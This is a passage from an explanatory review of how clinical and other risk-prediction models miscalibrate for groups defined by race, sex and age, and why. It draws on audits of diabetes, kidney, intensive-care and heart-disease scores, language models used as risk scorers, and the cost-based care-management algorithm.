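For yes-or-no outcomes, the smaller error was 5 percentage points and the larger was 10. The advantage shrank with the larger error, probably because a method that learns from a model's errors has more to learn from when they are large.

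Two of the three losses at the smaller size came when the error depended on a characteristic unrelated to the outcome. Pockets are formed without using the model's errors, so if a model is wrong for people with a certain surname, and surname does not predict the disease, the pockets will mix the affected people with everyone else. In one such scenario, the combined audit scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.75 for groups learned from the errors. The third loss came when risk rose at both ends of a scale but the model was wrong at only one end.

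These results support the method for errors related to the outcome, but Modenesi and colleagues compared it with groupings built into their own audit, not with the published search systems. The audit also raised too many false alarms when outcomes were related within units such as hospitals. With 150 such units and no planted error, it flagged something in 9.1% of runs instead of the intended 5%.

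### Two reasons for a gap between groups

Suppose a model underestimates risk by 2.5 percentage points on average in group X and has no average error in group Y. The gap might arise because more members of X are in a pocket of the population where the model underestimates everyone's risk. It might also arise when both groups are spread equally across the pockets, if the model makes a larger error for X than for Y within one of them.

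| Explanation | Group | Share in the sicker pocket | Error in the sicker pocket | Error in the healthier pocket | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | X | 1/2 | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |
| | Y | 1/3 | +10 | −5 | 0 |
| Gap within a pocket | X | 1/3 | +17.5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| | Y | 1/3 | +10 | −5 | 0 |

Comparing X with Y gives the same result whether one group is more concentrated in a sicker pocket of patients or the model treats similar members of X and Y differently. The two causes need different remedies. If the cause is concentration, raising the predictions for everyone in the sicker pocket and lowering them for everyone in the healthier one removes the gap. If the model treats similar members of X and Y differently, applying the same correction to both groups leaves a gap.

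Modenesi and colleagues found both in the synthetic care-management data, which cover 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them from Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the original score understated Black patients' health needs. The score had no detectable error overall because overestimates in four pockets offset the underestimate of 0.78 conditions in the fifth, which holds a third of the patient-years. Patients in the fifth pocket typically have high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. In the second set of pockets, the error was larger among the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, where the score predicted 4.3 conditions and patients had 7.7.

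Overall, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because Black patients were more often in the high-blood-pressure pocket, which held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. But within that pocket the score still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more, and two other pockets also had a detectable gap. If the four healthier pockets are treated as one, the difference in concentration accounts for roughly 0.2 of the 0.65, so most of the gap seems to lie within pockets.

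A check by race alone would have missed a gap between women and men in the same pockets. Modenesi and colleagues trained a model to predict cost, then converted its predictions into conditions in the same way. It overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, with a detectable gap in all five pockets. A model trained directly on the number of conditions had no detectable error or gap in any pocket, although it still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.13 more overall. The data are synthetic, so the figures may not hold for the original patients.

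### Intensive care and the pockets without enough data

Intensive care units use the APACHE IVa score to compare their death rates with the rate expected for patients as ill as theirs. In 20,923 stays at 40 US hospitals, it predicted that 11.0% of patients would die in hospital, but 8.1% did. Researchers already knew that the score overestimated deaths, and the pocket audit showed where it did so.

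| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, half of the stays | 5.4% | 2.4% | −3.0 (−4.2 to −1.9) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | −0.2 (−2.2 to +1.7) |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% | −4.3 (−8.5 to −0.03) |
| Neurological | | | Not tested |

A hospital with many low-risk patients could therefore seem to save more lives than expected only because the score is wrong for them. The finding for ventilated patients is weaker, because its interval barely excludes zero and it would not meet the stricter limit that the simulations suggest for patients grouped in hospitals. Modenesi and colleagues also label this whole analysis exploratory, because they added it after they had used the audit data for another purpose.

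They could not test the neurological pocket because more than a fifth of its stays came from one hospital, so an error there might reflect that hospital rather than the score. They also could not compare Hispanic with White patients, because most of the Hispanic patients came from a few hospitals. They could compare Black and White patients in only two broad pockets, and found no gap in either.

Wide intervals also limited the comparisons in other audits. One audit of a model that predicts hospital readmission among patients with diabetes could compare Black and White patients in 20 of 37 pockets, and it found no gap in any of those 20. But only 9% of Black patients' hospital stays were in pockets where the data could rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

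An audit of two models that detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays also could not establish whether their errors differed by sex. Neither model had a detectable overall error, yet both underestimated the probability of fluid by 23 to 28 percentage points in a subset with about 3% of the images. In that subset, one estimate of the error was 12 points larger for women than for men, but the interval for that difference ran from −8 to +31. About half of the women's images were in other subsets that had too little data to compare the sexes.

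Part of the shortage comes from how the data are split. In simulations based on the intensive care data, Modenesi and colleagues put whole hospitals into either the discovery or the audit data, and about 70% of the patients with a planted error were in untestable pockets. When they divided individual stays at random instead, that share fell to 13%. An audit based on the random split can find more errors, but it applies to future patients at the same hospitals, not to a hospital that is about to start using the model.

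## Which groups have been found to be underestimated?

The clearest underestimates involve race and ethnicity. Diabetes models that ignore race underestimate risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people, and an international kidney disease model underestimated risk for patients in India. The direction of the error also depends on the outcome being predicted. For example, an intensive care model overestimated deaths among Black patients. Findings for women and older people conflict, and several audits found errors too small to distinguish from zero.

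### Diabetes scores that leave out race

Screening for type 2 diabetes takes time and money, so doctors offer it only to people whose risk is high enough. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at a 1.5% chance of having the disease, because earlier research suggests that patients typically benefit from screening above that level. The paper uses a US health survey of 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 to build two models, one based on age and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) and another that also includes race and ethnicity.

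The model without race underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for White people. The model with race did not make these systematic errors. Two hypothetical patients show how the errors affect screening:

| Patient | Prediction without race | Actual risk | Calibration error in points | Screened? | Likely to benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | close to 2% | about +0.8 | No | Yes |
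| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.6 | Yes | No |

Errors of less than one percentage point matter here because the threshold is low. Under the model without race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test expected to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have a test expected to do them more harm than good. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that common diabetes calculators err in the same directions if they ignore race.

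These errors are from a model with only two other inputs. A model that also used family history or blood pressure might have smaller errors, because those inputs would reflect some of the differences between groups.

### Indian patients with kidney disease

The label "Asian" covers many populations, and a model can be wrong in different ways for each. An international research network developed a tool for patients with IgA nephropathy, a disease in which an antibody collects in the kidneys' filters and damages them. The tool estimates a patient's risk of losing half their kidney function or reaching kidney failure. The network built it on 2,781 patients and tested it on another 1,146, but neither group included anyone of South Asian ethnicity.

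Bagchi, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The International IgA Nephropathy Network Prediction Tool Underestimates Disease Progression*, tested the tool on 316 patients at a hospital in New Delhi. Over a median of 2.8 years, 87 had one of the two outcomes. The tool ranked patients well, with a concordance (a version of the AUC for events that happen over time) of 0.845. However, it underestimated risk at every level, slightly for low-risk patients and more for high-risk patients.

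One of the tool's two versions uses race, with only four categories: Chinese, Japanese, White and other. Indian patients count as "other", and this version underestimated their risk by more than the version without race. Adding race to a model therefore does not help a group that was missing from the development data, and it can make the predictions worse.

Part of the underestimate may come from how Bagchi and colleagues selected patients. They excluded people with less than six months of follow-up unless the disease had already progressed, which kept patients who progressed early but removed some who had not. They also note that patients with mild, stable disease may have stopped coming to the hospital, which treats many people from distant rural areas. Both would make the observed risk look too high. But a study that followed patients in south India for over three years also found that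 the tool underestimated risk, especially in higher-risk patients. The tool therefore probably does underestimate risk, though by an uncertain amount.

The results differ for other Asian populations. The tool performed well in a large group of Chinese patients, but in another, mostly Chinese group, the version that includes race overestimated risk over three years. An audit that combined Indian and Chinese patients into one "Asian" group could therefore find no error for either.

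### Intensive care patients by race

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day*, trained a neural network to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within 30 days of entering intensive care. Its inputs include age, sex and measurements from the first six hours, but not race. They trained it on 45,756 patients at a Boston hospital and tested it on another 9,806 there. The paper reports errors as predicted minus observed rates, so the table reverses their signs. The intervals are approximate and depend only on each group's size and death rate.

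| Race or ethnicity | Patients | Died | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,465 | 9.4% | −0.4 (−1.1 to +0.4) |
| Black | 895 | 7.7% | −2.4 (−4.2 to −0.7) |
| Hispanic | 348 | 8.1% | −0.7 (−3.5 to +2.2) |
| Asian | 272 | 12.1% | +1.8 (−2.1 to +5.7) |
| Other or unknown | 1,826 | 16.7% | +3.0 (+1.3 to +4.7) |
| Everyone | 9,806 | 10.6% | +0.1 (−0.5 to +0.7) |

The overall error is close to zero because the group errors nearly cancel. The network predicted about 60 too few deaths among patients in the "Asian" and "other or unknown" categories, and about 47 too many among everyone else. For Black patients it predicted a death rate of 10.1%, about a third higher than the actual rate of 7.7%.

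Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged the "Black" and "other or unknown" groups for recalibration because the calibration error for each exceeded 2 points. They checked 18 groups by race, sex, age and type of unit without correcting for the number of comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction, the underestimate for the "other or unknown" group would still be statistically significant, but the overestimate for Black patients would be borderline.

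The "other or unknown" category is hard to interpret because it combines people from several backgrounds with people whose race nobody recorded. It also has the highest death rate, possibly because staff are less likely to record race when a patient arrives too ill to answer questions. If so, the network's error would have more to do with how ill these patients were than with their race.

This network does not use race as an input and overestimated risk for Black patients, whereas the diabetes model without race underestimated it. Leaving out race can cause error in either direction, depending on whether a group's risk is higher or lower than expected from its other characteristics.

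The network's errors at other hospitals were almost as large as those between racial groups. A version that uses only routine records underestimated deaths by 1.8 points at a hospital in Bern and overestimated them by 1.9 points across 208 US hospitals, although the US data included only 18% of its inputs. An error found for one racial group in Boston may therefore be different elsewhere.

Older severity scores can be much further off. Ismukhamedova and colleagues also tested SAPS-II, a points score that doctors have long used to grade how ill intensive care patients are, and converted it into probabilities with its published formula. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.183. Giving every patient the base rate of 10.6% would have been more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.095. The APACHE IVa score that Modenesi and colleagues audited also overestimated deaths.

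### A model with no error in any group

In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model of heart disease and stroke from the records of 6,940 patients in a Pennsylvania health system. Within three years, 29.6% of them had an event. The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) was 1.00 for Black patients, White patients, women and men.

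That result is weak evidence of good calibration because the method almost guaranteed it. The model is a logistic regression with sex and Black race among its inputs, and Harris and colleagues calculated the ratios on the same patients they had used to fit it, so the predicted and observed totals had to match for women, men and Black patients. White patients make up 86% of the non-Black patients, so their predicted total had to be nearly right too.

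Some calibration error remains after fitting. The integrated calibration index (ICI) was 0.015 for Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for the other three groups. Small samples inflate the ICI, but there were more Black patients than White ones, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. The higher ICI suggests that the model overestimates risk for some Black patients and underestimates it for others, though an average error of 1.5 percentage points is small when almost 30% of patients have an event.

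The model also underestimated risk for the 261 people who used both cocaine and methamphetamine, with an O:E ratio of 1.21. It has an input for using only cocaine but none for using both drugs, so nothing forced the predicted and observed totals to match for this group. Because the group is small, the interval around the ratio is wide and includes 1.

Tests on new patients give better evidence that a model is calibrated. In the Boston intensive care network's test data, the calibration error was +0.2 points for men and 0 for women, with approximate intervals of less than one point either way.

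### Women and heart disease

The Pooled Cohort Equations, the older US model of heart attack and stroke risk, have separate versions for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. This should prevent average errors by sex in the data used to develop them, but not in other populations. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* (Zhang, Gillespie and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which the equations overestimated risk by 75% to 150% in three large groups, two of them all women.

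Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest the opposite. They counted deaths from heart disease and stroke over ten years among 6,644 Americans aged 40 to 79 who had joined a national health survey between 1988 and 1994.

| Group | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.98% | 4.11% (3.13% to 5.40%) | +0.13 |
| Women | 1.75% | 2.70% (2.07% to 3.53%) | +0.95 |
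| Everyone | 2.82% | 3.37% (2.75% to 4.13%) | +0.55 |

About one and a half times as many women died as predicted. When Zhang and colleagues divided the results by sex and race, the predictions failed a calibration test for White and Black women but passed it for Mexican American women and for men of all three groups. The underestimate was largest for women with the highest predicted risk.

These figures are poor evidence that doctors using the original equations underestimated women's risk. Zhang and colleagues used the same risk factors as the published equations but estimated new coefficients from the survey itself, separately for each sex and race. A model's predictions for the people it was fitted to should come close to the right total, so a shortfall of a third suggests a problem with the fit or the calculation. One of the models for women had 11 terms, but only 132 women died, and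 Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small number of deaths might have played a role.

A model can also label women high-risk much less often than men without underestimating either group's risk. Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, tested CHARGE-AF, a score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The score doesn't use sex as an input. Among people aged 65 to 74 in a database of US health records, the share of women labelled high-risk was 33 percentage points lower than the share of men. Among those who developed atrial fibrillation, the gap was 31 points. A perfectly calibrated score could produce both gaps if women's risk is lower. Showing that the score underestimates women's risk would require comparing their predicted risk with the share who developed the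 condition.

### The youngest and the oldest patients

Among the British women described by Riley and colleagues, the Framingham score overestimated risk in middle age but underestimated it at ages 70 to 74. QRISK2 did not show this pattern.

In their UK Biobank comparison, Kastrati and colleagues instead found overestimates for older people. That result may partly reflect who took part. Only 5.4% of the people invited to UK Biobank joined, and Kartoun and colleagues found much less atrial fibrillation among them than among patients of the same age in US health records. Volunteers who are healthier than average will have fewer events than a model predicts, even if the model is accurate for the general population.

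The largest study of age is also by Kartoun and colleagues. They tested the Pooled Cohort Equations on 3.7 million people in the US database, 198,000 patients of a Boston-area health network and 408,000 UK Biobank participants. They measured calibration slopes in ten-year age bands and published the results for White women in the most detail. In the US database, the slope was lowest in the youngest and oldest bands and above 0.7 in the bands between them. For CHARGE-AF, the slope fell steadily with age.

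For events that happen over time, the slope describes how the actual hazard (the rate at which people have events) changes with the predicted hazard. The last column shows how much the actual hazard changes when the predicted hazard doubles.

| Score | Age | Calibration slope | Actual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, White women | 40–49 | 0.58 | 1.5 times as high |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, White women | 70–79 | 0.47 | 1.4 times as high |
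| CHARGE-AF | 45–54 | 1.22 | 2.3 times as high |
| CHARGE-AF | 85–90 | 0.42 | 1.3 times as high |

Kartoun and colleagues interpret a slope below 0.7 as a sign that a model generally overestimates risk, and one above 1.3 as a sign that it underestimates risk. The slope alone can't establish either, because it measures the spread of the predictions, not their average. Suppose a prediction of 12% is right for a typical White woman in her seventies. With a slope of 0.47, a woman with a prediction of 6% would have an actual risk of about 9%, and one with a prediction of 24% would have a risk of about 17%. The equations would underestimate risk for the healthier women in this group and overestimate it for the sicker ones.

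The study is strong evidence that the equations fit the youngest and oldest women badly, but it does not establish whether they overestimate or underestimate risk for those age groups as a whole. Asian and Hispanic people have no separate equations, and Kartoun and colleagues scored them with the equations for White people. The results for "White" women therefore include some women from other groups.

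The Boston intensive care network had no clear calibration error at any age. Its error was −0.4 points for patients aged 18 to 49, 0 for those aged 50 to 64, +0.5 for those aged 65 to 79, and +0.3 for those aged 80 and over. All the approximate intervals include zero, and the widest extends 1.7 points either way.

Discrimination is a different matter, because it fell with age in every one of these comparisons:

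| Model | Youngest group | AUC or concordance | Oldest group | AUC or concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF | 45–54 | 0.72 | 85–90 | 0.57 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, White women | 40–49 | 0.66 | 70–79 | 0.58 |
| Intensive care network | 18–49 | 0.95 | 80 and over | 0.85 |

Riley and colleagues similarly found that QRISK2 ranked patients by risk less accurately in medical practices where the average patient was older. When a model distinguishes less well between a frail 80-year-old and a healthy one, more of the older people at very high risk will receive predictions that are too low, even if the model doesn't underestimate older people's risk on average.

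### Language models as risk scorers

A language model can produce a risk score without being trained on the task, by answering a question about a person. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on data from a US census survey. For each of 160,000 people, they described ten characteristics in words, including race, and asked the models whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They obtained a probability both from the likelihood that the model assigned to each of two multiple-choice answers and by asking it directly for a number.

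The language models ranked people fairly well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. With multiple-choice questions, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for a logistic regression trained on similar data. Models trained only to predict text gave probabilities too close to 50%, while versions trained further to follow instructions often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. Asking for a number usually improved the calibration of the instruction-trained versions. For example, GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

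Cruz and colleagues also compared the scores of Black, White and Asian people who had the same actual chance of a high income. The instruction-trained versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the widest gaps. On average, Mixtral's score was 17 percentage points lower for a Black person than for an Asian person with the same chance, and Yi's was 13 points lower. The other models had much smaller gaps, and some of the versions trained only on text gave Black people higher scores.

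The predicted outcome here is a desirable one, so a lower score could count against somebody who applies for a loan or a flat. The 17-point gap is between two groups, and part of it could come from scores that are too high for Asian people. Much stronger models have replaced all of these since 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The study still shows that related models can make errors in opposite directions, so the results of auditing one version cannot be assumed to apply to the next.

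More recent evidence comes from medicine. Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, adapted a medical language model to answer 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, such as whether a patient will die within a day or receive a particular diagnosis. Its inputs include laboratory results, recordings of the heart's electrical activity and information from similar past patients. The ECE was higher for older patients:

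| Age | Patients | Share of "yes" outcomes in the test data | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,028 | 27% | 0.096 | 0.93 |
| 40–54 | 1,073 | 42% | 0.115 | 0.92 |
| 55–69 | 1,938 | 52% | 0.138 | 0.90 |
| 70–84 | 1,598 | 57% | 0.136 | 0.89 |
| 85 and over | 719 | 60% | 0.173 | 0.87 |

The AUC fell with age, as it did for the heart and intensive care models. The ECE also differed by sex (0.144 for men and 0.114 for women). Among ethnic groups, it was lowest for Black patients (0.114) and highest for Asian patients (0.141), though there were only 225 Asian patients.

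The rise in ECE with age does not show that the model underestimates older patients' risk, because ECE does not distinguish underestimation from overestimation. Shafiq and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for it.

The selection of test patients is a further problem. For each question, Shafiq and colleagues kept every patient with a "yes" outcome and only about as many with a "no", so a diagnosis that 1% of emergency patients receive appears in about half of the test records. A model that correctly gave emergency patients a risk of about 1% would look as if it badly underestimated the risk. They warn that the figures do not represent the calibration the model would have in an ordinary emergency department.

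The sampling could also explain part of the trend with age, because both the ECE and the share of "yes" outcomes in the test data rise with age. To find out whether the model underestimates risk for older patients, researchers would need to measure the signed error in each age band on emergency patients as they arrive, not on a sample chosen by outcome.

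## Why do models underestimate some groups?

Some underestimates arise when developers fit the model, for example because they leave out race or assume a straight-line relationship between age and risk when the true one is curved. Others arise from the data. A disease may become more common in one group after training, doctors may miss it more often in that group, or treatment may prevent it. An auditor with outcomes from new patients can usually find fitting errors. The effects of treatment and missed diagnoses are harder to detect, because they also distort the outcomes used to check the predictions.

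### What fitting guarantees

A logistic regression predicts a person's risk p from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

logit(p) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The software looks for the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood, which is the sum over people of y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p), where y is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives one equation per input:

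sum over people of x × (y − p) = 0

The intercept b₀ acts like an input that equals 1 for everyone, so the errors y − p add up to zero over the whole training set. A group's indicator equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so its fitting equation includes only the members' errors, which also add up to zero. The predicted and observed totals therefore match in the training data for every group with its own indicator.

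A group without an indicator has no such equation. So in the running example, a model with only an intercept can underestimate risk for group B, and a model with an indicator for B can still underestimate it for B's older half.

A model with separate indicators for sex and for age over 60 can still be wrong for combinations of the two. Suppose 40 more young men have the event than the model predicts. The errors must add up to zero for men, for women, for the young and for the old, so the model must predict 40 too many events among old men, 40 too many among young women and 40 too few among old women. Any remaining error has this alternating pattern, which checks by sex and by age cannot detect. Adding an indicator for one of the combinations, such as old women, would remove it.

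If age enters the model as a number of years, fitting the model makes the errors, each multiplied by the person's age, add up to zero. This rules out an error that rises steadily with age, but not one that follows a curve. The table shows a model with age as its only input, fitted to equal numbers of people at five ages.

| Age | Actual risk | Predicted risk | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
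| 40 | 4% | 2.4% | +1.6 |
| 50 | 4% | 4.4% | −0.4 |
| 60 | 6% | 7.8% | −1.8 |
| 70 | 12% | 13.6% | −1.6 |
| 80 | 25% | 22.8% | +2.2 |

The model underestimates risk for the youngest and oldest people and overestimates it for those in between, even though its average error is zero and the error has no straight-line trend with age. A smooth curve of the error against age will show this pattern.

### When ordinary training is enough

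Most machine-learning models do not satisfy these equations exactly, but a similar result holds for them approximately. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*, compared the event rate among everyone with a given score with the rate among members of one group with that score. They proved that the average difference, taken over the whole population, is at most

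2 × √(excess loss)

Here the loss is the Brier score, and the excess is how much worse the model scores than the best possible prediction from the same inputs plus the person's group. A model with almost no excess must therefore be nearly calibrated by group, even if its developers never considered the groups.

Because of the square root, "nearly perfect" is a strict condition. In the running example, the Brier score is 0.0900 when everyone is given 10% and 0.0894 when each group is given its correct average. For this excess of 0.000625, the theorem allows an average difference of up to 5 points. The actual average is 2 points, including the 5-point error in group B. The theorem protects small groups even less because it concerns an average over everybody. An excess of 0.0001 can occur with an error of 7 points in a group that makes up 2% of the population. Liu and colleagues also showed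 that no better bound than the square root is possible in general.

For the Brier score, the excess loss has three parts. The first comes from having too little data to find the best model of a given type, and it shrinks as the data grow. The second comes from using a type of model that is too simple, such as a straight line for a curved risk. The third arises when the group matters for the outcome but cannot be determined from the inputs, and more data cannot reduce it. The diabetes model that used only age and body mass index had this third problem.

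In tests on US census records, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produced models that were fairly close to calibrated by group, including groups defined by combinations of characteristics if they were large enough. Kelly and Smyth's neural network had large calibration errors across age on similar census data, but it was also overconfident by about 20 points overall. Its loss was therefore far from the best possible, so the theorem guaranteed little about its calibration by age.

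Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, provide evidence on how much the inputs need to reveal about a person's group. They first removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, to widen the difference between the two groups' rates. They then trained models without the person's group as an input and measured how well a separate classifier could recover the group from each model's internal representation of the data. The gap in the last column is the difference between the two groups' calibration errors.

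| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | AUC for recovering the group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (US) | Women, men | 6%, 31% | 0.93 | 2 |
| High-level occupation (Netherlands) | Women, men | 20%, 62% | 0.77 | 22 |
| High rate of violent crime (US communities) | Smaller, larger Black share | 15%, 69% | 0.79 | 23 |
| Reoffending within two years (US) | White, Black defendants | 24%, 54% | 0.68 | 13 |
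| Credit default (Taiwan) | Women, men | 12%, 25% | 0.63 | 8 |

The US income model had a small gap despite very different base rates, probably because details such as being a husband or a wife reveal a person's sex. In the Dutch data, the model overestimated women's chance of a high-level occupation by 12 points and underestimated men's by about 10. The gap was only 1 point in two tasks with chest X-rays, where a classifier could identify sex almost perfectly from the images. The artificially low base rates make the gaps larger than they would be in the original populations.

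Some developers try to make a model fairer by training it so that nobody can recover a person's group from its internal representation. When Parikh and colleagues did this to the US income model, the gap rose from 2 points to 23, because the model now overestimated women's chance of a high income by about 12 points and underestimated men's by 11. An ordinary audit by group on data the model has not seen detects all of these errors.

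### Few cases and the pull towards the majority

Including an indicator for a group helps only if the training data contain enough of its members. With 20 members and a true risk of 15%, the observed rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and in about 4% of samples no member has the event. In those samples, the model would give every member a risk of almost zero.

Developers often prevent such extreme results with a penalty on large coefficients, which shrinks each one towards zero. A common version, the ridge penalty, subtracts (λ/2) × b² from the log-likelihood for each coefficient b, where λ sets the strength. For a group's indicator, the fitting equation then becomes

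observed events − expected events = λ × b

The right-hand side was zero without the penalty. If the group's risk is higher than that of other people with the same characteristics, b is positive and the model predicts too few events. If the group's risk is lower, the model predicts too many. In both cases the penalty pulls the group's prediction towards the majority's.

A given number of missing events produces a larger average error in a smaller group. Suppose group A has 8,000 members and a risk of 8.75%, group B has a risk of 15%, and λ is 50.

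| Members of group B | Actual risk | Predicted risk | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15% | 13.8% | +1.2 |
| 200 | 15% | 10.4% | +4.6 |

Developers usually choose the penalty strength λ to give the best predictions over everybody, so the majority largely determines its value. Other methods can have a similar effect. For example, a decision tree that requires at least 500 people in each final branch cannot give a group of 200 its own branch.

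Auditors can in principle detect this error, but a group with few members in the training data often has few in the audit data too. An audit of another 200 members of B would find an error of about 4.6 points, with an interval of ±4.9 that includes zero. Comparing groups by ICI does not solve this, because noise inflates ICI in small groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a published comparison in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest.

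### A base rate that changes after training

A model can be calibrated for a group when its developers finish it and underestimate the group's risk a few years later. By Bayes' theorem, a person's odds of having a disease equal the odds in their group multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how common the person's characteristics are among people with and without the disease. Suppose the disease becomes more common in the group but still produces the same symptoms and test results. The likelihood ratios then stay the same and only the group's odds change, so

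logit(actual risk) = logit(predicted risk) + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

The model's calibration intercept for group B is off by the difference in log-odds between the old and new base rates. If the base rate in group B rises from 10% to 20%, that difference is 0.81, and each member's odds are 2.25 times as high as predicted. A member with a predicted risk of 4% has an actual risk of 8.6%, and one with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of 49%. If the base rate in group A stays at 10%, the predictions for A remain correct.

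Parikh and colleagues give examples of changes that might affect only one group, such as new diagnostic criteria that fit that group better or a new contraceptive pill that changes women's risk but not men's. Developers can also cause such a shift by adding extra cases of a rare disease to the training data. In one experiment, Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The gap in calibration error grew whichever training method they used.

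Models can underestimate risk at particular hospitals for the same reason. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes models that predict antibiotic resistance at four academic hospitals, notes that even after recalibration, each prediction reflects the average rate of resistance in the hospitals that supplied the training data. A hospital where resistance is more common would therefore get predictions that are too low.

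Not every difference between populations has this effect. If the new patients are simply older, and the model accounts for age correctly, its predictions rise with the patients' actual risk.

Some common fairness checks cannot detect a change in base rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when only the base rates within groups change, the share of cases that score above a fixed threshold stays the same in each group, and so does the share of non-cases. An audit that compares only these error rates would therefore miss the change. A calibration audit detects it if the audit uses recent outcomes from the place where doctors use the model, but outcomes for a ten-year risk of heart disease take ten years to collect.

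### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Models can also underestimate a group because the recorded outcome is not the one that matters, as happened in the best-known case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the commercial score that Modenesi and colleagues later audited on synthetic data. Patients selected by the score can receive extra care from dedicated nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

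The data came from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for the extra care. The hospital asked doctors to consider it for their other patients in the top 45%.

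At the cut-off score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol.

The score underestimated Black patients' illness because it predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year. It was well calibrated for cost across race. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so at the same predicted cost, Black patients were sicker on average.

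Obermeyer and colleagues offer several explanations for the lower spending. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Discrimination and a lack of trust in doctors may also contribute. In a trial in Oakland that they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned to a Black doctor.

A simulation of fairer enrolment replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

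They also trained three new models, again without race, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
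| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive and ill patients reasonably well, so an overall measure of performance would have shown little difference between them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the third.

PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* quotes a spokesman for the company Optum, who said that such tools should never replace a doctor's expertise and knowledge of the patient. The enrolment records suggest that doctors corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them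 had been chosen.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate how ill they were. The blood tests and blood pressure readings strongly support the finding because they show the same pattern and don't depend on a diagnosis.

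Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit against costs alone could not have detected the problem. An auditor needs a second outcome that is closer to the programme's purpose, and has to know to look for it.

### Diagnoses that doctors miss

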